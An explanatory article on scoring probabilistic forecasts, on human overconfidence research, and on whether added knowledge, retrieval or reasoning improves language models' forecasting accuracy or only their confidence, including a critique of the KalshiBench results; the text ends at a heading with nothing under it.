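# Does more knowledge make language models better forecasters or just more confident?

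## How to tell a better forecast from a more confident one

Forecasting with language models means asking an AI system trained on very large amounts of text how likely a future event is. The user asks a question with a definite answer, such as whether a central bank will cut its rate in March, and the model returns a probability between 0 and 1. People have long made such forecasts by weighing news, history and their knowledge of the subject. Researchers call this judgmental forecasting, to distinguish it from statistical forecasting, which extrapolates from long series of numbers. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave the usual reasons for automating it: human forecasts are slow and expensive, most come with little or no explanation, and a model has knowledge of nearly every field.

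Giving a model more information does not necessarily make its probabilities more accurate. Suppose a model puts the chance of an event at 70%, reads twenty news articles and moves to 90%. The articles may have contained real evidence, or they may have repeated one another and the model counted each repetition as new evidence. A single forecast is not enough to distinguish these cases, but a few hundred with known outcomes often are, if they are scored on the right measures.

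### Scoring a probability

One question that Halawi and colleagues collected, dated 17 April 2023, asks whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would leave the launchpad intact and under its own power before 1 May. A frozen valve had just stopped one attempt. The rocket did so on 20 April, and the question resolved, or was settled, as Yes. Scorers record Yes as 1 and No as 0. If someone had given a launch a probability of 0.7 on 17 April, the launch would not have shown that 0.7 was right, because a forecast of 0.3 also allowed for a launch.

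Probabilities therefore have to be checked against the outcomes of many forecasts. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) defines a forecaster as calibrated if the observed frequencies match the stated probabilities, so about 80% of all the events given a probability of about 0.80 should happen. An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities more extreme than the outcomes justify. Events it puts at 90% might happen 60% of the time, and events it puts at 5% might happen 20% of the time. An underconfident forecaster gives probabilities that are not extreme enough.

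The standard score for a set of forecasts comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed taking the difference between each probability and its outcome, squaring it, and averaging the squares:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. (Brier's own formula added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.)

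Counting only right and wrong calls would lose most of the information in the forecasts. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) give the example of two models that assign probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 to the same event. Both predict that it will happen, so the count would score them the same. Their squared errors differ, at 0.2025 and 0.0025 if the event happens and 0.3025 and 0.9025 if it does not. Compared with the 0.55 forecast, the 0.95 forecast has an error 0.2 lower when it is right and 0.6 higher when it is wrong.

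Squaring also makes the Brier score strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability he or she actually believes. Brier had this in mind when he wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". If the true chance is 0.7 and the forecaster reports f, the expected score is 0.7(1 − f)² + 0.3f², which simplifies to (f − 0.7)² + 0.21. This is lowest, at 0.21, when f = 0.7, and exaggerating to 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.04.

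Brier scores are hard to interpret because they are based on squared errors, so the team behind ForecastBench, a public ranking of AI and human forecasters, now reports a transformed version. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the Brier Index as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Superforecasters, people selected for exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, have a Brier score of 0.086 in the paper after adjusting for question difficulty, or an index of 70.6. Someone who said 70.6% for every event that happened and 29.4% for every event that did not would get the same score. Someone who said 51% and 49% instead would score only 51 despite being on the right side every time, so the index is not a percentage of correct answers.

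Kučinskas and colleagues at first described the index as strictly proper too, but withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers objected. On a single question, the index depends on the absolute error rather than the squared error, so the best tactic is to answer 0 or 1. The incentive to exaggerate nearly disappears with ten independent questions, and ForecastBench averages Brier scores over hundreds of questions before converting the average to the index. Calculating the index for each question and then averaging would favour extreme answers, making it unsuitable for testing overconfidence.

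### Three forecasters and one hundred questions

Suppose 40 of 100 questions resolve Yes. Forecaster A knows only how often such questions resolve Yes, says 0.4 every time, and gets a Brier score of 0.24. Forecaster B knows something about the individual cases and sorts the questions into two groups of 50. B says 0.6 for every question in the first group, where 30 resolve Yes, and 0.2 for every question in the second, where 10 do. B scores 0.20. Forecaster C sorts the questions exactly as B does but says 0.9 for the first group and 0.05 for the second, and scores 0.256.

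C knows more than A and does worse. C even does slightly worse than somebody who says 0.5 throughout.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out in 1973 how to split the score so that one can see why:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Computing the terms starts with grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Miscalibration is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its questions that resolved Yes, averaged over all the forecasts. For C, the gaps are 0.3 (0.9 stated against 0.6 observed) and 0.15 (0.05 against 0.2), and their squares average 0.056. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's share of Yes outcomes and the overall share, averaged the same way. Both of C's groups are 0.2 away from the overall share of 0.4, so its discrimination is 0.04. Uncertainty is the overall share of Yes outcomes times the share of No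 outcomes, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. It depends only on the questions and is largest when Yes and No are equally common. C's score is therefore 0.056 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.256. B has the same discrimination as C but no miscalibration, and A has neither discrimination nor miscalibration.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, reaches the same terms by subtraction. Take C's forecasts and replace each with the frequency actually observed in its group; the result is B. Replace them all with the overall frequency and the result is A. Miscalibration is then C's score minus B's, discrimination is A's minus B's, and uncertainty is A's score alone. (Siegert and most statisticians say reliability and resolution where this account has miscalibration and discrimination.)

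Research on language models also often uses expected calibration error (ECE), which measures only calibration, and area under the curve (AUC), which measures only discrimination. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) compute ECE by sorting forecasts into ten bins of equal width, finding the gap between the average probability and the share of Yes outcomes in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil explain AUC for medical diagnosis as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a disease is rated more likely to have it than a randomly chosen person without it. In forecasting, AUC is the chance that an event that happened was given a higher probability than one that did not, with ties counting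 half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Forecaster | Says | Brier score | Brier Index | Miscalibration | Discrimination | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 always | 0.240 | 51.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.6 or 0.2 | 0.200 | 55.3 | 0 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.9 or 0.05 | 0.256 | 49.4 | 0.056 | 0.040 | 0.225 | 0.71 |

AUC depends only on how a forecaster ranks the questions, so C's exaggeration doesn't change it. If a model learns something useful about individual cases, its discrimination and AUC should rise. If it only becomes more confident in its existing judgments, both stay the same while miscalibration and ECE rise. The Brier score combines discrimination and calibration, so a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. C's fault is also much easier to fix than A's. Recalibration, which applies a rule fitted to earlier forecasts with known outcomes, could turn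 C's 0.9 into 0.6 and 0.05 into 0.2. No such rule could turn A into B, because A has no basis for ranking the questions.

Real models can have similar overall scores but differ in calibration. When Wang and colleagues let both models search for news, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57.5 on the Brier Index and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.4, but Claude's calibration error was 0.110 and GPT-6 Astra's was 0.058. Somebody could use either model to rank events by likelihood, but has a reason to prefer GPT-6 Astra when deciding whether a probability is high enough to act on.

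A low calibration error alone is little proof of a good forecast, as A's zero shows. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, found a drastic case among image classifiers, which assign a probability to each possible label for a picture. An earlier study had recommended a correction that did very well on calibration error. Resin applied it to seven classifiers on a set of pictures with 100 possible labels and also computed the other terms. Miscalibration fell by more than 90%, but the correction wiped out most of the discrimination, the Brier score more than doubled, and the share of pictures labeled correctly fell from 77.5% to 48.3%.

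The measures are also less precise than their decimals suggest, partly because of how forecasts are grouped into bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the same rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with nine, ten and eleven bins and got three drastically different plots. They propose letting an algorithm choose the bins, with one constraint, that the observed frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. Most work on language models still uses fixed bins, and a small difference in ECE on a few hundred questions deserves little weight.

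Discrimination scores are harder to interpret when a test mixes topics. Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that decompositions like Murphy's suit repeated forecasts of one class of event, such as rain. Tests of language models mix elections, company earnings and film openings. Earnings questions resolve Yes more often than questions about coups, so a model can improve its discrimination score just by giving them higher probabilities, without any insight into a particular company or country.

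Sample size also limits what anyone can conclude. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) used Murphy's terms to compare five ways of organising copies of one Claude model on 100 questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. Three of the five patterns they had predicted appeared, but no difference between any two ways of organising the copies was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

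A Brier score of 0.25 is often too easy to beat. If most questions in a set resolve the same way, a forecaster can beat it by giving the base rate, the frequency of Yes outcomes, every time. Doing this on the later half of Li and colleagues' 3,000 Polymarket questions scored 0.216. The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody knows the exact frequency beforehand, as Brier noted of his own rain forecasts. But if a model can't beat the base rate, its score gives no evidence that it has useful information about the individual questions.

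### Where a model's knowledge comes from

A language model can draw on three sources of knowledge when it forecasts. The largest is training, in which a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. The model retains much of the text's content. Larger models tend to retain more, and newer ones have usually been trained on more recent text. Li and colleagues isolate this source by giving the model only a question.

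Retrieval adds outside knowledge by searching for documents and giving them to the model before it answers. Wang and colleagues measure its effect by asking the same model the same questions with and without search.

Reasoning differs from the others because it brings in no new facts. The model writes out intermediate steps before giving a number, and developers can control how much it writes through a setting called reasoning effort. While writing these steps, the model may recall a relevant base rate it would otherwise have overlooked, or connect two separate facts. It may equally add more arguments for its first answer.

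Most forecasting systems combine all three, and the design of Halawi and colleagues became the usual pattern. A model first writes search queries, some based directly on the question and others on smaller questions within it. For an election, these might cover campaign finances and economic indicators as well as polls. A cheaper model then rates the relevance of each article that news services return, using its title and first 250 words. The system drops the low scorers and summarises the rest. The forecasting model receives the question, the exact rule for resolving it, the key dates and the best summaries, with instructions to restate the question, add relevant information of its own and reason to a probability. Because any one answer may be erratic, the system repeats this several times with different prompts and models and combines the results in a trimmed mean, an average that limits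 the pull of the most extreme answers. On 914 test questions, the whole system scored 0.179, against 0.149 for the combined forecasts of people on the platforms that supplied the questions.

Later systems give the model more freedom. *AIA Forecaster* describes one that Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a model each choose what to search for, read the results and search again. The researchers first had another model read all the forecasts and settle on a final number, but this did worse than a simple average because the model gave too much weight to outlying forecasts. They succeeded by having that model find the points on which the copies disagreed, such as a disputed fact or a base rate, and run extra searches on those. The system then recalibrates the answer.

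It is hard to tell from such a system's overall score which source of knowledge helped. If a new version forecasts better, the improvement may come from the model, the search engine, the longer reasoning, the averaging or the final adjustment. Comparisons that change only one of these are more useful than rankings of whole systems, but less common.

### Why the questions must postdate the training

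Every model has a training cutoff, the date its training data end. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) illustrates why the cutoff matters with a question about whether a country will enter a recession by the last quarter of 2023. A model with a cutoff before that quarter has to reason about the answer, but one with a later cutoff may simply recall the reported outcome.

A model that recalled the outcomes would look like an excellent forecaster on all the measures above. It would give high probabilities to events that happened and low ones to events that didn't, so its discrimination would rise and its extreme confidence would appear justified. Because newer models have later training cutoffs, they would also seem to improve from one version to the next on any fixed set of old questions. Testing that doesn't rule out recall therefore biases the evidence towards the conclusion that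 more knowledge makes models better forecasters.

The cleanest remedy is to ask about events that have not happened yet. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) includes only questions with no known answer at the time of the forecast, so scores arrive weeks, months or sometimes years later. A backtest is quicker because it uses past events, but lets the forecaster see only what was public before a chosen date. Wang and colleagues set that date at 1 July 2026, after the pretraining cutoffs of the models they compared. They note that restricting search is not enough, because it cannot remove what a model already remembers. Backtest questions also go out of date as newer models are released with later cutoffs. Halawi and colleagues took their questions from June 2023 onwards, and by the time ForecastBench appeared, the latest models had cutoffs later than the whole set.

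Karger and colleagues warn that the training cutoffs developers give are estimates, and that further training after a model's main training may add later facts. Li and colleagues' table of models gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a cutoff of January 2026, a month after the release date in the same row. They count every market that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards as falling after the cutoff, but they list later cutoffs for three of their four Claude models, so some of those forecasts could reflect outcomes in the training data. Wang and colleagues checked their own questions for this problem by looking at models' scores without search. The best model reached an index of 55.0, only five points better than always saying 0.5. A model that had learned the outcomes in training would probably have scored much higher.

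Researchers hold three views of what happens to forecasts as models gain knowledge. The first is that models, as people often do, keep growing more confident after their accuracy has levelled off, as if B were turning into C. The second is that models that know more forecast better, because the added knowledge gives them B's ability, which A lacks, to tell events that will happen from those that won't. The third is that confidence can be corrected separately from knowledge, so a forecaster like C, with good information but bad probabilities, needs its probabilities rescaled rather than more facts.

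## What more information did to human forecasters

The idea that confidence keeps rising after accuracy levels off comes from experiments on people. The two most often cited date from 1965 and 1973. In the usual design, people choose an answer, state how likely it is to be right, receive more information about the same case and answer again. At each stage, the experimenters subtract the share of right answers from the average confidence to get a simple measure of overconfidence.

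The share of right answers is a cruder measure than Murphy's split of the Brier score. If someone keeps all the same answers but learns which are likely to be right, their discrimination improves while their share of right answers stays the same. Flat accuracy in these studies therefore means that people did not choose better answers, but it doesn't quite prove that they learned nothing.

### The studies behind the claim

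Stuart Oskamp, in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), gave 32 judges a case file on one person in four instalments, each covering a later period of the person's life. Eight were clinical psychologists, and the rest were graduate and undergraduate psychology students. After every instalment, the judges answered the same 25 questions about the person's personality. Each question had five answers to choose from, so guessing would have got 20% right.

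| After instalment | Right answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 33.2% | 7.2 points |
| 2 | 23.0% | 39.2% | 16.2 points |
| 3 | 28.4% | 46.0% | 17.6 points |
| 4 | 27.8% | 52.8% | 25.0 points |

The judges' accuracy rose by less than two points from start to finish, while their confidence rose by almost 20. But their accuracy was never more than about eight points above guessing, so the file can't have helped much with these questions at any stage. All 32 judges also read about the same person. If that person's life happened to be a poor guide to the answers, every judge would have gone wrong in the same way, and adding more judges would not have revealed the problem.

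Richards Heuer's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter the CIA published for intelligence analysts, discusses Oskamp's result alongside a smaller, more famous one from the psychologist Paul Slovic. Slovic showed eight experienced horse-race handicappers, people who judge horses' chances for betting, a list of 88 variables from past-performance charts, such as the weight a horse would carry and the jockey's record. Each handicapper chose the five variables he would most want, then the 10, 20 and 40. He then ranked the top five horses in each of 40 past races, using real data with nothing to identify the horses. He did this four times, with more of his chosen variables each time, and gave his confidence on a scale from 0 to 100%.

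The online teaching notes *Additional information* report how well handicappers picked winners in ten-horse races, where guessing would have picked 10%. With five variables, the handicappers picked 17% of the winners, close to the 19% they expected. Their accuracy stayed at 17% with ten variables and with all 40, but they expected 24% with ten and more than 30% with 40.

The evidence for this well-known result is thin. Slovic presented it in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, at a meeting of finance researchers in California in May 1973, and described the study as still under way. Heuer cites an unpublished manuscript. Eight people each judged 40 races, which gave 320 picks at each level of information, and about 54 of those were right. Luck could have moved the 17% by four points in either direction even if the picks had been independent, and they weren't, because all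 eight people judged the same races. The study could easily have missed a real improvement of two or three points. Three handicappers got worse with more information, two got better and three stayed about the same, but a single extra winner changed any one handicapper's score by 2.5 points. The rise in confidence is better supported, because it appeared in all eight.

Slovic's design also made the later information less useful. The handicappers had picked their five favourite variables first, so by their own account the other 35 mattered less. This makes it unsurprising that their accuracy didn't improve, and harder to defend their growing confidence.

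Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, ran three studies of the same question and concluded that confidence rises more than accuracy as people receive more information. In one study, described by the psychologist Art Markman for The Health Care Blog, people who knew college football well saw six measures of each team's performance that season, such as average yards gained, but not the teams' names. They predicted the winner and the margin and gave their confidence. After each prediction they received six more measures, reaching 30 by the fifth and last prediction. Accuracy rose modestly, from 63% to 67%, while confidence rose from 68% to 79%. Markman treats accuracy as unchanged, but the four-point gain allows a rough estimate of how much the extra information helped.

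Suppose every prediction had carried the average confidence. The expected Brier score would then be

accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + (confidence − accuracy)²

With six measures this comes to 0.63 × 0.37 + 0.05², or 0.236. With 30 it comes to 0.67 × 0.33 + 0.12², which is also 0.236. The participants picked more winners, and their extra overconfidence cancelled the whole of the gain. Had they stayed at 67% confidence with all 30 measures, they would have scored 0.221. (Real participants vary their confidence from game to game, so their actual scores would have differed.)

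Extra information can also make predictions less accurate. Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, asked people to predict the results of professional basketball games from the teams' win records and the halftime score. Half the participants also learned the teams' names. Those participants were less accurate because they relied less on the statistics, and some of the drop came from picking familiar teams against the odds. Yet the names made basketball fans more confident, and the fans believed that knowing them improved their predictions. In a repeat of the experiment with real bets, fans who knew the names earned less money but still believed the names had helped.

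Recalibration could lower the confidence of Tsai's participants by 12 points, but it could not correct the judgments of Hall's fans, who had favored familiar teams over teams with better statistics.

### Why confidence rises without accuracy

One explanation is that later information mostly repeats what came before. A football team that gains a lot of yards will usually score a lot of points, so someone who knows the first number learns little from the second. In the CIA chapter, Heuer argues that most information an analyst receives either adds detail on factors already considered or concerns factors that barely affect the judgment. Accuracy depends on having the right values for the few factors that matter and understanding how they fit together. The rest still raises confidence because it makes the conclusion seem better supported.

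A second explanation is that people can't combine many pieces of information, even when each would add something. Heuer describes an experiment in which stock analysts predicted the long-term price gains of 50 securities from figures such as earnings growth and dividend yield, then explained how much weight they had given each figure. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the predictions to find the weights the analysts had actually used. In at least eight studies of this kind, the fitted model described the experts' decisions better than the experts' own accounts did. Their decisions depended mostly on a few factors, although they thought they were weighing many.

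Slovic's study of horse handicappers suggests that inconsistent judgment can cancel the benefit of extra data. In the part of his talk reproduced in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), Slovic compared the rankings the handicappers gave when they judged the same race twice. They often changed their choice of winner or the order of the other horses, and did so more when they had more variables. Someone who weighs 40 numbers a little differently each time adds random error to every forecast, which can cancel out whatever the additional numbers contributed. Tsai and colleagues conclude that people don't allow for their limited ability to use information, and judge their confidence as though they had made full use of everything in front of them.

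People also tend to read new information as support for what they already think. Markman points out that with 30 measures of a football team, some will favour either side, so more evidence makes it easier to find pieces that fit. Heuer thinks that intelligence analysts "form a picture first and then select the pieces to fit". Consistent with this, people become less confident when they have to look at the evidence against their view. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013) reviews experiments that made people argue against their own answer or consider alternatives. These modestly narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by lowering confidence, without improving the answers.

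Irrelevant information can make people feel better informed without making them more confident. In *Information Illusion*, Oehler, Horn and Wendt (2025) asked 196 business students to estimate the prices of three stocks three months ahead, with cash prizes for the best estimates. For one stock, the students saw only a price chart and past returns. For another, they also saw items from the company's accounts, and for the third, they saw all this plus facts such as the number of employees and the location of the headquarters. The more they saw, the more they felt that they had the relevant information, but neither their price estimates nor their accuracy changed. The extra information also did not make them expect to win more. Students who were less prone to overconfidence lowered their expectations, which brought them closer to the true odds, while the more overconfident students did not change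 theirs.

### When accuracy kept up

Fischhoff and Slovic (1978), in *A Little Learning*, expected people to become overconfident after studying examples that taught them nothing. In their first experiment, people studied ten handwritten copies of a short Latin sentence for five minutes, then judged whether an American or a European had written each of ten new copies. Only one of the two groups got practice copies labeled with the right answers. Fischhoff and Slovic had chosen samples that they thought nobody could learn to tell apart.

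They were wrong about that. People who had seen the labels got 77.0% right and were 74.5% confident, compared with 53.3% right and 64.5% confident for people who hadn't. The labels raised accuracy by nearly 24 points and confidence by only 10, turning overconfidence into very slight underconfidence. The same thing happened when people used seven diagnostic signs to tell malignant ulcers from benign ones. After seeing eight labelled cases, they got 76.3% right, compared with 58.5% without labels, and were again slightly underconfident.

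The next tasks were close to impossible. People had to say whether a stock would rise or fall over the following month based on its price chart, which of three horses had won a race, or whether a child's drawing came from Europe or Asia. Labelled examples hardly helped with any of these. With stocks, people who had seen labelled examples got 49.3% right and were 64.3% confident, while people without labels got 44.0% right and were 67.1% confident. People were overconfident even without labelled examples, and the examples did not add to it. Fischhoff and Slovic noticed that people without labels averaged about 65% confidence almost regardless of the task. When they warned 76 participants that the drawings might be impossible to tell apart, and that anyone who felt totally uncertain could answer 50% every time, only six did so.

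This doesn't fit neatly with the results for Oskamp's judges and Slovic's handicappers, whose confidence rose with each instalment of information. Study design may explain some of the difference. The judges and handicappers went over the same cases repeatedly, and people given more material and the same question may feel obliged to be surer. Fischhoff and Slovic compared separate groups, each of which answered once. But design can't be the whole explanation, because Hall and colleagues also compared people who had the team names with people who didn't, and the names still raised fans' confidence.

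In Haran and colleagues' first study, 183 people saw a crowded picture for four seconds and had to say which kind of object appeared most often. They could look again as many times as they liked. Those who looked more often were right more often (the correlation was 0.42), more confident and better calibrated. The people who looked most tended to score high on actively open-minded thinking, a disposition to seek out and weigh evidence against one's own view. In the second study, the experimenters fixed the number of looks, and this disposition no longer predicted accuracy. Its advantage in the first study therefore seems to have come from gathering more information, rather than from something else such as taking more care over the answer.

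In the second study, Haran and colleagues randomly assigned 220 people to two, five or eight looks. Accuracy rose from 61.0% with two looks to 71.7% with five, then levelled off at 71.0% with eight. Confidence kept rising, from 55.7% to 63.7% to 70.1%. Oskamp's curve has the same shape, but here people with two or five looks were underconfident, and those with eight were almost perfectly calibrated. A rise in confidence after accuracy levels off is therefore a fault only if confidence was already high enough.

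The same people did badly on another question about the same pictures. They had to give a range that they were 80% sure contained the total number of objects, but their ranges contained it only about 40% of the time, however often they had looked. So whether someone appears overconfident can depend on the form of forecast the experimenter asks for.

In the third study, 200 people predicted the winners of ten professional football games and could ask for up to ten facts about each. They asked for about two on average, got 56.5% right and were 70.6% confident. People who asked for more facts did better on the six games won by the team with the better record, and worse on the other four. Haran and colleagues interpret this as a sign that information helps when it is valid. That is true, but forecasters can make little use of it because they can't tell which group a game belongs to until it is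 over. Facts about past form make people more likely to pick the favourite, so whether those facts improve accuracy depends on how often favourites win.

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) is by far the largest study of real forecasts. It analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years, in a tournament on world events run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. One question was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. IARPA tried to leave out easy questions, where the event looked less than 10% or more than 90% likely. Forecasters could revise their probabilities as often as they liked, and most spent several hours a week on research. They knew that the organisers would compute their Brier scores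 and rank them on a leaderboard.

The forecasters' accuracy and confidence rose together. In the first month they were 59.0% confident and 57.0% right, and in the last month of the third year they were 76.4% confident and 76.1% right. Because the mix of questions changed over that time, Moore and colleagues also followed each question from opening to close. Both measures rose as the closing date approached, and confidence stayed slightly higher than accuracy throughout. Across the whole tournament, average confidence was 65.4% and accuracy was 63.3%. The analysis left out the superforecasters of the second and third years, so a few exceptional people do not explain the result.

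Some of the improvement required no research. Suppose forecasters must predict whether a treaty will be signed by 30 September. If nobody has signed it by the 28th, the answer is almost certainly no. The passing of time is strong evidence that is easy to interpret, unlike the later chapters of Oskamp's case file. The tournament is therefore good evidence that people adjust their confidence appropriately when the facts become clearer, but weaker evidence about someone who reads another 20 articles while the outcome remains as uncertain as before.

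### What separates the two sets of results

The biggest reason these results differ is how relevant the new information was to the answer. In the handwriting and ulcer experiments, people could learn a usable rule from labelled examples, and their accuracy rose faster than their confidence. In the stock and horse-racing experiments, they could learn almost nothing from the examples and stayed far too confident. Heuer draws a similar distinction within intelligence work. Analysts follow agreed procedures to judge whether a military division is ready for combat, so more complete and more accurate data improve their judgment. They have no agreed way of deciding which facts matter when they judge where a country's politics is heading, so their conclusions depend at least as much on their assumptions as on the data. Many of the questions people most want forecast are like the political one.

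Redundancy probably matters too, but the evidence for it is less direct. Slovic's handicappers had already used the variables they valued most before they received the later ones, and Tsai's participants received one season statistic after another about the same teams. We would expect each addition to contribute less under these conditions. Neither study separates how much of the rise in confidence came from repetition and how much came from the quantity of numbers.

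Feedback and scoring are a popular explanation for the tournament's good results, but the evidence is only suggestive. Moore and colleagues contrast their forecasters with the political experts whom Philip Tetlock followed for a book published in 2005, who had little timely feedback and no rewards for accuracy. Those experts' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 12 points on average, by over 20 points on long-term forecasts in their own fields, and by about three points on short-term forecasts outside their fields. But the two studies involved different people, questions and time horizons, and the IARPA tournament had no unscored group for comparison. If feedback had been teaching people to be calibrated, forecasters with three years' experience should also have been better calibrated than those with one, but they weren't, and calibration was good from the outset. Moore and colleagues still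 suspect that regular feedback mattered, perhaps by making the effect of training last.

Nor does a reward for being right seem to be enough. Haran's football forecasters competed for small prizes and were 14 points overconfident.

The evidence for training is better, because Moore and colleagues assigned it at random. Some forecasters took an hour-long online course that taught them to ask how often similar events had happened, to average different opinions and to beware of overconfidence. The researchers also assigned some people to work alone and others to online teams of about 15. People who worked alone without training were 4.3 points overconfident over the following year. Training alone reduced this to 2.0 points, mainly by lowering confidence. Working in a team without training reduced it to 2.8, mainly by raising accuracy, and forecasters who had both were 0.7 points overconfident.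 Forecasters' ratings of their own expertise on a question had little relation to their accuracy or calibration.

Even in this favourable setting, people who claimed to be certain were less reliable than the averages suggest. About 8% of all forecasts gave an outcome a probability of 100%, and those outcomes happened 84% of the time, less often than outcomes given 95%, which happened 90% of the time. Extreme forecasts did worst when people made them early, before most of the evidence had arrived.

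## The view that language models mostly become more confident

Some researchers think language models resemble Oskamp's judges, whose confidence grew with each instalment of the file while their accuracy hardly changed. They treat accuracy and calibration as separate abilities, and argue that making a model more capable improves its accuracy but not its calibration. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) calls calibration "a distinct capability requiring targeted development". *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that because models learn from what people write, they are prone to pick up human biases, and overconfidence is one of the most widespread.

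### KalshiBench

Nel's evidence is a test called KalshiBench. Its questions come from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people trade contracts on future events. Nel drew 300 questions at random from those that closed after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the five models in the test. The questions covered 46 days, and 40% resolved Yes. More than 60% were about sport, politics or entertainment.

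Each model received a question and the rules for resolving it. It had to reason in writing, answer "yes" or "no", and then give a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer was "yes". The prompt also included an instruction to be calibrated and an explanation of what that meant.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score | "No" answers | Probabilities of "yes" below 50% |
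|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.120 | 0.227 | 191 | 177 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 0.298 | 0.347 | 211 | 70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 0.297 | 0.346 | 228 | 117 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 0.395 | 0.433 | 231 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 0.284 | 0.339 | 204 | 42 |

The five models had similar accuracy, between 64% and 69%, but their calibration errors differed by a factor of three. Answering "no" every time would have been 60% accurate. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better than forecasting the base rate for every question, which would have scored 0.241. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which Nel ran at its highest reasoning effort, had the worst calibration and used about two million tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than any other model. Nel concluded, in what became KalshiBench's best-known claim, that extended reasoning makes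 calibration worse, perhaps because a model that writes at length produces more arguments for its first answer.

### What GPT-5.2's numbers meant

The claim depends on treating GPT-5.2's numbers as probabilities of "yes", but the model was probably reporting its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. It answered "no" to 231 questions but reported a number below 50% only once. If the numbers were probabilities of "yes", then about 230 times it predicted that an event would not happen while giving it at least an even chance. Those "no" answers were right 66% of the time, so the model is unlikely to have given them by accident.

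A model might answer "no" and write 95, meaning that it is 95% sure of "no", when the prompt required the probability of "yes", which would be 5. If the event did not happen, the intended forecast would have a squared error of 0.0025, but reading the 95 as the probability of "yes" would give an error of 0.9025.

The same mix-up explains two figures in Nel's paper that seem to contradict each other. In one table, GPT-5.2 is wrong on 27.7% of the forecasts it made with more than 90% confidence. In another, its "accuracy" in the same range is 33.7%, which would make it wrong about two-thirds of the time. The first figure compares the model's answers with the outcomes. The second is the share of questions that resolved Yes (35 of 104), whatever the model had answered. Across all confidence levels, the forecasts counted as accurate in the second table total 121, which is the number of questions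 that resolved Yes. GPT-5.2 answered 196 correctly. If most of its confident answers were a correct "no", few of those questions would have resolved Yes, and the second figure would be low because the model had done well.

GPT-5.2 was still overconfident. Its average confidence was 80% and its accuracy was 65%, a gap of nearly 15 points, while chance would rarely produce a gap of more than five or six points on 300 questions. The mix-up does not affect average confidence, because Nel's calculation treats a 5% chance of "yes" and a 95% chance of "no" as equally confident. Without the mix-up, however, GPT-5.2's ECE would be roughly 0.15 instead of 0.395, and Alibaba's Qwen3, with a gap of 16 points, would be slightly more overconfident than GPT-5.2.

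The base-rate result is also in doubt. Qwen3, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered "no" far more often than they gave "yes" a low probability, so they seem to have mixed the two ways of reporting. Claude's two counts nearly match, and it scored best. KalshiBench may therefore have partly measured whether a model followed the instructions. The rough formula applied earlier to Tsai's football predictions gives the other four models scores between 0.236 and 0.251. The base rate's score is 0.241, and the formula is too imprecise to show which of them beat it. For Claude it gives 0.215, compared with a reported score of 0.227.

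Nel also did not test any model both with and without extended reasoning. The three models that Nel describes as having extended or enhanced reasoning were overconfident by 12 to 16 points, and the other two by less than 10. That fits the idea that reasoning inflates confidence, but the five models come from five developers and differ in many other ways. KalshiBench is good evidence that several leading models of late 2025 were overconfident when they forecast without looking anything up, but it is poor evidence about the cause.

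### Why training might inflate confidence

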